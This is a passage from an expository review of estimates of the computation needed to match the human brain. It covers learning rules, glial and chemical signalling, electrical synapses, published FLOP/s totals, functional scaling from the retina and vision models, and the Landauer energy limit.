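Neuroscientists widely regard standard backpropagation as biologically implausible. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that each weight change in backpropagation depends on all downstream neurons, whereas evidence from the cortex suggests that a synapse responds only to the two neurons it joins, and perhaps to a chemical signal shared by many cells. The error must also travel back through exactly the same weights as the forward signal. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) notes that synapses generally carry signals one way, so the brain would need a second set of connections that matched the first. According to *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* (2026), the two sets would have to stay matched even as learning changed them.

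These objections are about how a synapse could get the information it needs. They have little bearing on the amount of arithmetic, and the proposed replacements don't need much more of it. *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* (2024) describes some models in which a pyramidal cell receives ordinary input on one set of dendrites and feedback on another. Marblestone expected the brain to do something like this, and thought that using the feedback to update the cell's synapses would take little computation. *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes several challenges of training neural networks* (2024) found that adding Oja's rule improved networks whose backward weights did not perfectly match the forward ones. By the count above, that addition takes a few FLOP per weight.

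Equilibrium propagation is another alternative. The network settles into a stable state, something nudges its output towards the right answer, and it settles again. Each synapse then changes according to the difference between the two states:

> Δw = η × (x₂ × y₂ − x₁ × y₁)

The subscripts mark the first and second states, and the update takes 5 FLOP. On an ordinary computer, the settling may take many steps and account for most of the computation. In a brain, it would consist of ordinary signals between neurons, which the estimates for transmission and firing already include.

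Some learning rules need less computation than gradient descent. In one family, the network makes random changes and keeps those that lead to a reward. Learning this way takes longer as the network grows, and the neuroscientist Blake Richards told Carlsmith that people learn from less data than such a rule would need. Richards favoured a rule whose computation scales like backpropagation's.

Second-order learning methods would need far more computation, because they also use the curvature of the error, meaning how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. With 2 × 10^14 weights, a full table of these interactions has 4 × 10^28 entries, so recalculating it once a second at one FLOP per entry would take 4 × 10^28 FLOP/s. Approximations can need much less computation, but there is little reason to include either in an estimate for the brain. Christiano thought it extremely implausible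 that the brain uses second-order methods, and Marblestone had seen no proposal for how it could.

### Synapses with several memories

A synapse with a single weight hardly learns if the weight changes slowly, but new experiences overwrite old memories if it changes easily. In 2016, Benna and Fusi proposed a model in which each synapse has a chain of variables, starting with the weight itself. Each later variable responds more slowly and pulls its neighbours towards its own value, so a brief experience alters the weight at once but leaves the older memory further down the chain mostly intact.

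Suppose that updating a variable takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition for each of its two neighbours, or 6 FLOP in total. Updating all 30 variables in a chain once then takes 180 FLOP. But the slower variables need fewer updates. If each needs half as many as the one before it, the whole chain takes fewer than 12 FLOP per update of the first variable.

Carlsmith very tentatively estimated that a synapse with several internal variables takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a synapse with one. The low end comes from a 2018 study by Kaplanis and colleagues, who added 30 variables per synapse to artificial learning systems and found that running time rose by only 1.5 to 2 times. But running time can rise little despite a lot of extra arithmetic if the computer spends most of its time on something else. The study is better evidence that the extra variables help the systems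 retain what they learned earlier. Some theorists argue that real synapses must have interacting internal variables like these, and that they have the molecular machinery for them.

The table shows what each rule would add to the worked example, which has 2 × 10^14 synapses and 10^14 spike arrivals per second. The last column is for a computer that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived.

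| Rule | FLOP per update | FLOP/s, one update per arriving spike | FLOP/s, one update per millisecond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple Hebbian | 3 | 3 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^17 |
| Oja's rule | 5 | 5 × 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Gradient descent, doubling transmission at 10 FLOP | 10 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Benna-Fusi, slow variables updated less often | 12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| Benna-Fusi, all 30 variables updated together | 180 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 3.6 × 10^19 |

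The choice of learning rule changes the total by a factor of 60, and the choice of when to update changes it by a factor of 2,000. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning and thinks the true figure could be lower. Several of the experts he consulted were sympathetic to that range. Marblestone expected both three-factor rules and methods like backpropagation to fit within it. He thought thousands of FLOP per spike would be "very strange", because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms, each somewhat random.

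### Slow changes and spare energy

The best argument for a low figure is that many of the changes involved in learning are rare. Zuo and colleagues (2005) found that 3 to 5% of dendritic spines in adult mice disappeared over two weeks, and a similar share formed. If a human brain replaced 5% of its 2 × 10^14 synapses every two weeks, it would replace about 8 million per second, while 10^14 spikes arrived at its synapses each second. A computer could use a million FLOP for each replacement and need only 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. De Schutter told Carlsmith that networks of neurons can rewire themselves over tens of minutes. Even if the whole 5% were replaced in 20 minutes, a computer could use 1,000 FLOP for each replacement and need about the same number of FLOP/s.

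Long-lasting changes in existing synapses also seem infrequent. They require new receptors and other parts, which presumably take a lot of resources to build. In an early experiment on lasting potentiation, Bliss and Lømo used trains of stimulation lasting 3 to 15 seconds. Many of the chemical reactions involved take seconds or longer.

However, a synapse that rarely changes may still need constant monitoring. Spike-timing rules depend on differences of a few milliseconds, even if the resulting change takes an hour to appear. Marblestone made a similar point about three-factor rules, where setting the temporary marker at a synapse could take a lot of fast computation, even though dopamine acts on the marker much later. Slow chemistry can also involve many reactions. Carlsmith cites a suggestion by Bhalla (2014) that chemical processes perform about a million "computations per second" in each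 neuron. At one FLOP per computation, 10^11 neurons would need 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. The figure shows that a slow process could still take a lot of computation to simulate, though it isn't clear how many of those reactions a simulation would have to reproduce.

Carlsmith also considers using energy consumption to limit estimates of how much computation learning requires. In Lennie's energy budget for the cortex, maintaining neurons' resting voltage takes 28% of the energy, and producing spikes and reversing their effects takes another 26%. This leaves less than half for learning and everything else, including 10% for the resting voltage of glia. If computation were proportional to energy, adding learning to an estimate would less than double the total computation.

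The brain's energy budget gives good reason to doubt that the energy a process uses is proportional to the FLOP needed to simulate it. Neurons use more energy on their resting voltage than on spikes, yet a simulation can store the resting voltage as a constant and use almost no FLOP on it. Conversely, a chemical process that uses very little energy may take a lot of arithmetic to simulate. The energy argument therefore adds little to the argument from timescales.

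### Updating every synapse, or every channel

Learning would require much more computation if the computer had to update synapses between spikes, as it does in models where a synapse's changes depend on its calcium concentration. With an update every millisecond, even a rule that takes one FLOP per update would require computation at or above the top of Carlsmith's range.

A simulation may avoid most of this computation by updating a synapse at every time step only for the 50 milliseconds after a spike arrives. At one spike every two seconds, each synapse would need these updates 2.5% of the time, and the whole brain would need 5 × 10^15 updates per second. A rule that takes 3 FLOPs per update would then require 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 6 × 10^17. This works only if little of importance happens at a synapse that hasn't recently received a spike. Carlsmith sees updating at every time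 step as the most salient route to a higher estimate, and the calcium models make it a serious possibility. But a simulation may not need to track the calcium itself, because a simpler rule based on spike timing might produce the same changes in weight.

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the microprocessor study, favoured an estimate based on gradient descent, but argued that the brain may be optimising its ion channels as well as its synapses. A brain has far more ion channels than synapses, so the static model whose computation is doubled by learning might be much larger than the one Carlsmith uses.

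Sandberg and Bostrom's electrophysiology level has 10^16 variables. If learning tuned one setting for each variable, a rule that takes 3 FLOPs per update would need 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s with one update per second, or 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s with one per millisecond. Gradient descent through the full compartmental model would double the model's 10^21 FLOP/s. Neurons do change their channels with experience, which gives some support to the idea that learning tunes these settings. One update per second seems more likely to be enough for the changes themselves, since cells take time to build and move channels, but working out which channels to change could require tracking the neuron's activity much more closely.

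### Four tests for other signals

Brain cells also influence one another by means other than ordinary synaptic transmission. Following Amodei, Carlsmith asks separately whether these signals matter to the brain's tasks and whether including them would noticeably raise the estimated total. A signal can be essential and still take very little computation, like a computer's power switch.

Carlsmith gives four reasons why other brain signals might take less computation to simulate than ordinary spiking, though he treats none of them as conclusive. Slow signals need fewer updates, and rare signals need fewer calculations. A signal that affects thousands of cells alike can be represented by one number instead of thousands. A simulation can also leave out signals that don't affect the brain's tasks. Marder warned him that the usual division between fast and slow processes partly reflects the limits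 of experiments and models, and that the two interact in real nervous systems.

| Signal | Speed | Spatial precision | Frequency | Evidence that tasks depend on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuropeptides and other modulators | Mostly hundreds of milliseconds to minutes | Mostly groups of cells | Widespread, but some releases are rare | Strong |
| Astrocytes | About 0.1 seconds to many seconds | Sometimes a single synapse | Fewer astrocytes than neurons, but each touches many synapses | Moderate |
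| Electrical synapses | Under a millisecond | Two particular cells | Rarer than chemical synapses, but always active | Good in some circuits |
| Electric fields | Uncertain | Groups of cells | Uncertain | Weak |

### Chemical signals that spread

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how groups of neurons behave. They include neuropeptides, which are larger than ordinary neurotransmitters and spread through the fluid between cells. They may persist for minutes and travel hundreds of micrometres, whereas a neurotransmitter crosses a gap of about 20 nanometres. Leng and Ludwig (2008), whom Carlsmith cites, describe peptides as "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another. In the cells they studied, a single terminal may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of peptide, and a whole cell releases a packet of oxytocin only every few seconds.

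A rough calculation suggests that simulating slower chemical signals takes little computation. Suppose a simulation divides a 1.4-litre brain into 1.4 billion cubes, each 100 micrometres across, and tracks 100 chemicals in each cube. Updating each chemical ten times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, takes 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If every neuron also responds to all 100 chemicals ten times a second, at 2 FLOP per response, that adds 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The total is about a fifth of the 10^15 FLOP/s in the worked example for transmission.

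Marblestone was less sure that slow signals always take little computation, because the cortex has very many neuropeptides and they may interact in complicated ways. If every pair of the 100 chemicals had its own combined effect on each neuron, the same number of updates would take about 10^16 FLOP/s. If each synapse responded separately to all 100, the computer would need 200 FLOP per arriving spike, or 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s in total. Both assumptions are extreme, since a given cell has receptors for only some of the chemicals, but modulators could matter to the total if their effects are specific to each synapse or depend on many combinations.

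Research on the worm *C. elegans* has since weakened the assumption that these signals are always slow. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) used gene expression to map which neurons could signal to which through monoamines, such as dopamine, and through some neuropeptides. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a fuller draft map for neuropeptides. It describes a dense network without a single centre, in which researchers have rarely studied several of the most connected neurons. Both maps show possible connections, but not how quickly or strongly the signals act.

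Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how neurons affect one another. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in the heads of 113 immobilised worms and recorded calcium activity in the others. Of the 23,433 pairs of neurons they measured, 1,310 met a strict test for a functional connection, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity, whether directly or through other cells. A model based on the worm's wiring predicted the responses poorly, even after the researchers fitted the strength and sign of each connection to the data.

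To find out whether signals outside the wiring were partly responsible, they repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't properly release peptides and monoamines from the packets that carry them. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs were functionally connected in these worms. In normal worms, a neuron called RID strongly affected three types of neuron despite having few and weak outgoing synapses, but the responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs that were connected in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses. Some of their signals took less than a second, and as a group they were about as fast as the other connections.

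The 53 pairs are only 4% of the functional connections, although Randi and colleagues consider this a lower bound because their search would miss pairs that also communicate through synapses. They also caution that a worm's small size may make it unusually well suited to signals that spread by diffusion. In a larger brain, the same signals might be slower, weaker or more local. The worms were also genetically altered and less active than normal ones, which could have affected the results.

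The discovery matters for a simulation mostly because it means that a wiring diagram is incomplete. It has much less effect on the FLOP/s required, because a broadcast signal doesn't need a separate calculation for each pair of cells. Each sender can add to a local concentration, and each receiver can read it. The calculation for the human brain already allows ten updates per second, which is roughly enough to follow signals that take most of a second. Faster signals would need more frequent updates. At 1,000 updates per second, the neurons' responses alone would require 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

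### Astrocytes

Astrocytes are star-shaped glial cells whose thin arms wrap around synapses and blood vessels. They detect neurotransmitters, respond with changes in their internal calcium, and can then alter the activity of nearby neurons and the strength of synapses. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that astrocytes in zebrafish accumulate evidence that the fish's current actions aren't working, and then cause the fish to change its behaviour. This is good evidence that astrocytes do some of the brain's computing, but Zador doubted that glia matter to that computing.

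The zebrafish result needn't add much to the total, because accumulating evidence takes little more than a running sum. Astrocytes make up roughly 20 to 40% of glia, and the brain has about as many glia as neurons, so a human brain has perhaps 25 billion astrocytes. Updating one sum per astrocyte ten times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, would require 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

Astrocytes could require more computation because they contact synapses. Some respond to neural activity within about 120 milliseconds, and some detect activity at a single synapse. If an astrocyte needed a 10-FLOP calculation for every spike arriving at a synapse, the brain's astrocytes would require 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as transmission in the worked example. Carlsmith cites an estimate that one human astrocyte oversees about two million synapses. That can't be the average unless astrocytes' territories overlap enormously,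 because 25 billion astrocytes would then cover 5 × 10^16 synapses, at least 50 times the usual count. Dividing 2 × 10^14 synapses among the astrocytes gives about 8,000 each.

Astrocytes might therefore double the estimate, but a much larger increase would require each of their many branches to perform complex calculations. Kording also suggested a factor of two for glia, which he considered small compared with the other errors in these estimates. Carlsmith takes the fact that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron as a sign that neurons are more central, although, as with learning, energy use is a weak guide to how much arithmetic a simulation needs.

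### Electrical synapses and electric fields

At an electrical synapse, channels called gap junctions connect two cells directly, so current flows between them. These connections act in a fraction of a millisecond, often work in both directions, and pass on small changes in voltage that don't cause a spike. Pearlmutter thought they would be easy to model because they are few, roughly linear and free of delays.

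Current flows through an electrical synapse whenever the voltages of the two cells differ, so the computer has to update the connection at every time step rather than only when a spike arrives. Each update subtracts one voltage from the other, multiplies the difference by the strength of the connection, and adjusts both cells, which takes 4 FLOP. With 1-millisecond steps, each electrical synapse needs 4,000 FLOP/s, while a chemical synapse in the worked example needs 5. About 2.5 × 10^11 electrical synapses, or two to three per neuron, would need as much computation as all 2 × 10^14 chemical ones.

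To be negligible, electrical synapses would therefore have to be about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses, and Carlsmith cites only general statements that they are much less common. He expects them to add little, mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor, which is a weaker reason than he has for dismissing neuropeptides. Ten electrical synapses per neuron would add 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which would raise the total in the worked example several times over but keep it within his range. Some electrical synapses could instead lower the total, because the coupling is sometimes so fast, according to Marblestone, that modellers treat the connected cells as a single neuron.

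Active neurons also create weak electric fields that can affect their neighbours. These influences are called ephaptic effects. In a 2019 experiment, Chiang and colleagues found that a wave of activity could cross between two separated pieces of hippocampal tissue, where no synapse could carry it. But another study found that such fields changed a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while reaching the firing threshold takes about 15. The fields could still influence the timing of spikes in a dish, though in a living brain constant incoming signals might mask this effect.

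The computation needed to simulate the fields depends on the spatial and temporal resolution required. With cubes 100 micrometres across, 1,000 updates per second and 10 FLOP per update, simulating the fields across the whole brain would require 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Reducing the cubes to 10 micrometres across would raise this to 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Pearlmutter thought the coarser resolution would be enough, since a single number could represent the field at thousands of synapses. Marblestone would want to know whether fields can carry as many distinct combinations of signals as synapses can, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they do.

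Carlsmith was less confident about axon signals that aren't simple all-or-nothing spikes. A spike's height and duration can affect how much neurotransmitter a synapse releases, and so can smaller changes in the sending neuron's voltage. Adjusting the strength of each arriving spike would take only a few extra FLOP. But some neurons, including many in early sensory systems, release neurotransmitter continuously, and their synapses would need updates at every time step, as electrical synapses do. If 1% of the brain's synapses worked this way, a 2-FLOP update every millisecond would add 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

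## Totals for the human brain and how they compare with other methods

With mid-range inputs, the four terms in Carlsmith's formula add up to about 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. Synaptic transmission contributes 10^15, based on 10^14 spikes arriving per second at 10 FLOP each. Firing decisions contribute 1.3 × 10^15 if every neuron follows Izhikevich's two-variable model. Learning by gradient descent adds another 10^15, and chemicals that spread between cells add about 2 × 10^14. The three main terms are nearly equal, so halving any one lowers the total by less than a fifth.

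### Which term dominates

Other assumptions easily upset this balance. The second and third rows of the table use low and high inputs, and each later row changes one assumption from the first row. All figures are in FLOP/s.

| Assumptions | Transmission | Firing | Learning | Other signals | Total | Largest term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middling inputs | 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^15 | No clear leader |
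| Low inputs for the first three terms | 10^13 | 10^13 | 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^14 | Other signals |
| High inputs | 3 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^17 | Firing |
| Ten dendritic subunits per neuron | 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^16 | Firing |
| ELM neurons with running totals | 10^15 | 4 × 10^17 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^17 | Firing |
| A Hebbian update at every synapse each millisecond | 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^17 | Learning |
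| Transmission and learning updates at every synapse each millisecond | 2 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^18 | Transmission and learning |
| A seven-layer network for each neuron | 10^15 | 2 × 10^21 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^21 | Firing |

The high estimate uses 3 × 10^14 arriving spikes per second, with 100 FLOP per spike for transmission and another 100 for learning. It also uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and updates chemical signals 1,000 times a second. A higher rate of arriving spikes would be hard for the brain's energy supply to support. The resulting total is only twice the top of Carlsmith's range. A total far above 10^17 FLOP per second would require either neurons much more complicated than Hodgkin and Huxley's or synapses that need computation even when no spike has arrived.

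Carlsmith's argument that the other signals need little computation compared with the first three terms can fail at the low end. If those terms total only 3 × 10^13, updating 100 chemicals ten times a second takes about seven times as much computation. A total near 10^13 therefore requires simplifying the chemistry as well, for example by tracking ten chemicals once a second.

Underestimating a term can also distort the total more than overestimating it, because correcting an overestimate can lower the total only by that term's share, whereas correcting an underestimate can raise it without limit. Suppose that transmission, firing and learning each have an independent, even chance of needing more than 10^15 FLOP/s. The chance that none does is one in eight, so the total exceeds 10^15 FLOP/s with a probability of at least seven in eight. In practice, transmission and learning tend to rise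 and fall together because both depend on the number of arriving spikes, so the probability is somewhat lower.

### What Carlsmith's probabilities refer to

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks with the right software, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These estimates apply to any computer that can do the tasks, however little it resembles a brain. His median of about 10^15 is for running one specific type of brain model, which he chose because it best fits the mechanistic evidence he takes most seriously. He didn't give equally specific probabilities for the smallest computer that could do the tasks, because that raises further questions.

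The median supports the first statement. If there is an even chance that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to run the brain model, there is at least an even chance that it is enough by some method, since a less brain-like program might need less. The reverse doesn't follow. An AI system that did everything a person can do on 10^13 FLOP/s would show that 10^15 is enough, but not that the median for the brain model was too high.

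All these probabilities are degrees of belief, and Carlsmith based them partly on experts' intuitions. His median of 10^15 is a little lower than the sum of 3.5 × 10^15, but the two are consistent at this level of precision. With that median, however, he can't put the median for each of the three main terms at 10^15 unless he expects their errors to be almost perfectly correlated. He found the arguments for figures below his range stronger than those for figures above it. He also said that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary.

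### Published totals

Most published totals come from the formula for synaptic transmission alone. Carlsmith's review includes versions by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), the chip designer Carver Mead (1990), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1996), Bostrom (1998), Kurzweil (1999 and 2005), Sarpeshkar (2010) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) uses the same formula. The last column of the table gives each total recalculated with the worked example's 10^14 arriving spikes per second. Some of these writers counted FLOP, and others counted bits, "calculations" or synaptic operations.

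| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per arriving spike | Published total per second | Total with 10^14 arrivals per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merkle (1989) | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Mead (1990) | 10^16 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Freitas (1996) | 10^13 | 10 | 1 bit, or 1/64 of an operation | 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 10^17 | 5 × 10^14 |
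| Kurzweil (1999) | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil (2005), upper bound | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Sarpeshkar (2010), lower bound | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | 50 | 6 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Tegmark (2017) | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^14 |
| Ma and Guo | 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1 | 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 | 10^14 |

Some of the published totals don't exactly match their inputs. Mead's inputs give 10^17, ten times his published total, and Carlsmith also noticed an apparent error in the estimate. Bostrom's inputs give 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded down.

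Five of the nine estimates assign one operation to each arriving spike. Their published totals differ by a factor of up to 1,700, but would be identical if they used the same number of arriving spikes. They therefore disagree only about synapse counts and firing rates, and later measurements have narrowed the range of both. Carlsmith noted that if the basic approach behind the estimates he reviewed is wrong, none of them is a good guide. Because the estimates share a method, several totals near 10^16 are much weaker evidence than several separate measurements would be.

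*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* instead attributes the spread to what each writer counts, with estimates rising when they include dendrites, glia and slow chemical signals, but this is mostly untrue of the estimates in this table. Bostrom's 10^17 includes none of these, and is 100 times Tegmark's figure mainly because Bostrom assumed that neurons fire 100 times a second. The paper's central value of 10^16 is a reasonable summary of the literature, but it is a midpoint between estimates that share a method, so it also has that method's errors.

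Two estimates, by Sarpeshkar and Kurzweil, allow more computation per spike. Sarpeshkar counted 50 FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse: one to multiply by the synaptic weight, 40 for the response over 20 milliseconds, and the rest for learning. He also included firing decisions, apparently at 1,200 FLOP each time a neuron spikes. For 10^11 neurons firing five times a second, that is 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1% of his total. If the same neuron model ran continuously instead, firing decisions would take 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s and would be the largest term. Kurzweil's 1,000 calculations per spike were meant to cover nonlinear interactions in dendrites.

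A few writers counted something other than spikes at synapses. In 1958, John von Neumann ignored synapses and multiplied 10^10 nerve cells by about 14 impressions per second, which gave roughly 10^11 bits per second. Paul Thagard counted proteins, Jack Tuszynski counted states of microtubules (part of a cell's internal skeleton), and Tim Dettmers included computation in dendrites. All three reached about 10^21. Because they counted different things, one of them being right would be no reason to believe the other two.

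Merkle's second approach is a better check on the number of arriving spikes. He estimated the energy needed to send a spike a given distance and the number of synapses along that distance, and got about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second. This is a fifth of his first figure but 20 times the number of arriving spikes in the worked example.

### An estimate from maximum firing rates

Ma and Guo's total is the highest in the table based on one operation per spike, and almost all of the difference comes from the firing rate. They propose that the brain works through "neural spheres", small groups of neurons that they model as lying on the surface of a sphere to keep their connections short. They simulated groups of five and ten neurons and found that many settled into long repeating patterns of activity, which they suggest could store memories.

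To estimate computing power, they treat a spike as the result of adding one number from each of a neuron's 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. They assume that all 86 billion neurons fire as fast as their recovery time allows, between 1,000 and 2,000 times a second. In the most active network they describe, their simulated neurons fired only about 340 times a second. Carlsmith cites recordings in which fast-spiking cells from human cortex reached a similar maximum average of 338 spikes per second. By Lennie's energy figures, cortical neurons averaging 1,000 spikes per second would use nearly 800 times the cortex's normal energy.

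Ma and Guo's result is a maximum, as they say, because it is calculated for every neuron producing its maximum output at once. A simulation of a working brain doesn't have to match that. With an average of 0.5 spikes per second, the same formula gives 4 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

Their second calculation gives 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It starts from a storage capacity of 7.5 × 10^18 bytes, assumes that the brain works through all of it every 50 milliseconds, and counts one operation for every three 64-bit numbers. The problem is the storage figure, which Ma and Guo get by counting how many distinct times a neuron's activity could begin, in steps of 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds, the Planck time. Noise in ion channels can shift a spike by a millisecond, so a brain could tell almost none of these times apart. Their more conservative storage figure of 8.24 × 10^15 bytes would give about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s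 by the same formula, but that figure also uses the Planck time.

### Communication between neurons

AI Impacts based its estimate of the total on communication within the brain. It used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow links through a large network, and puts the brain at 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Across eight supercomputers, it found a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for each trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

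The TEPS estimate is the mechanistic method in different units. The low end of the brain's TEPS range is AI Impacts' low synapse count times its low firing rate (1.8 × 10^14 × 0.1), and the high end is its high synapse count times its high firing rate (3.2 × 10^14 × 2). Any error in those inputs therefore affects both methods equally. The TEPS estimate adds only the supercomputers' ratio of FLOPS to TEPS, which is about 530 FLOP per arriving spike, five times Carlsmith's high figure for transmission.

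That ratio depends on how engineers build supercomputers, and AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether brains are similar. They may not be, since *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites work attributing about 95% of neural energy to communication rather than to the equivalent of arithmetic. If brains devote that much more energy to communication than supercomputers do, the ratio makes the FLOP/s estimate too high. Carlsmith discusses communication methods only briefly, mainly to encourage further work, because he had not vetted the existing estimates.

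The TEPS figure may help show how large a real machine would need to be, although it can't set an upper or lower limit on the arithmetic. A supercomputer of the kind AI Impacts examined would need a rating of about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s to follow 10^14 links per second. If simulating a brain moves data in a similar way, the middle total of 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s would use only about 7% of that machine's arithmetic capacity.

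### Scaling up from one part of the brain

Functional estimates start from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scale up the computation the computer uses to the size of the whole brain. The result is enough computation to do the whole brain's job if the computer does everything that part does and replacing the rest of the brain takes no more computation per unit of tissue. Carlsmith's review lists several such estimates.

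| What the estimate scales up | Author | Operations per second for the whole brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The retina | Moravec (1988) | 10^14 |
| The retina | Merkle (1989) | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Working out where a sound comes from | Kurzweil (2005) | 10^14 |
| A piece of the cerebellum | Kurzweil (2005) | 10^15 |
| A "pattern recogniser" in the neocortex | Kurzweil (2012) | 10^14 |
| Image recognition, speech recognition and translation | Drexler (2019) | Under 10^15 |

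Moravec estimated that the retina performs the equivalent of 10^9 calculations per second, and multiplied by 100,000 to get 10^14 for the whole brain. The retina is a sensible place to start because researchers know roughly what it does. It has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, and about a million axons carry its output to the brain.

Newer models suggest that replacing the retina would take more computation. Carlsmith puts some of the deep networks that predict the spikes of individual neurons, including retinal ones, at 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. Even the lowest figure gives 10^13 FLOP/s for a million output cells, and Moravec's multiplier then gives 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain. But as the ELM neuron showed, a network's size can depend more on its design than on the cell it models. Some retinal models also share their early layers among many cells, so multiplying by the number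 of cells could count the same arithmetic repeatedly. Carlsmith treats these networks as even weaker evidence than the estimates from visual cortex.

Estimates based on image recognition are lower. ResNet-152 takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image. If a person recognises ten images a second, matching the tissue responsible takes 10^11 FLOP/s. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^13 FLOP/s if that tissue is 1% of the brain, or 10^14 if it is 0.1%. These percentages are only illustrative, and choosing them is most of the difficulty. Visual cortex also does more than classify images, and nobody has a full list of its other functions. If classification is a tenth of its work, these estimates are ten times too low.

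Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, compared three Google and Baidu systems with the brain's resources for similar tasks. In each comparison, a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s had an estimated 10 to 1,000 times the brain's capacity, so he thought such a machine would probably equal or exceed the brain. Using three tasks makes the result less dependent on the peculiarities of vision. However, AI systems could already do all three tasks well, and the parts of the brain that researchers couldn't yet imitate may need more computation for their size.

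Most of these estimates don't depend on how many FLOP a synapse needs per spike, so comparing them with the earlier table can reveal an error shared by every estimate in it. Kurzweil's cerebellum figure is an exception. It comes from a simulation of 10,000 neurons that took 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, and he multiplied the per-neuron figure by 10^11 neurons. Izhikevich's model takes 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, so the two totals agree largely because both assume a similar amount of computation per neuron.

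Carlsmith takes the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low. That seems about right, because if replacing brain tissue generally took 10^20 FLOP/s, it would be surprising that image classifiers do so well with so little compute, although the functions they lack could explain some of the gap. The estimates help much less in choosing between 10^14 and 10^16, because the choice of percentage alone can change them by a factor of 100.

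### The physical limit

Landauer's principle, from physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Erasing one bit must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 K, a brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase only so many bits per second:

> k_B T ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^−21 joules
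>
> 20 watts ÷ (3.0 × 10^−21 joules) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016, more than twice as high, because he used 1.3 × 10^−21 joules for the energy per bit. He may have used the base-10 logarithm of 2 in the formula instead of the natural logarithm, which would give that value. Carlsmith also cites a limit by de Castro of 10^23 operations per second for rapid, automatic thinking. This limit is harder to explain, because that many operations would use about 300 watts at the Landauer energy.

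The calculation uses no synapse counts, firing rates or models of neurons, so its errors are independent of the mechanistic method's. It gives only an upper bound, and that bound is on bit erasures rather than FLOP/s. Converting it to FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer can reproduce the effect of each erased bit with at most one FLOP. A FLOP usually handles many bits, so the true limit could be lower. Ma and Guo count 128 bits for each double-precision operation, which would put the limit at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s for 20 watts.

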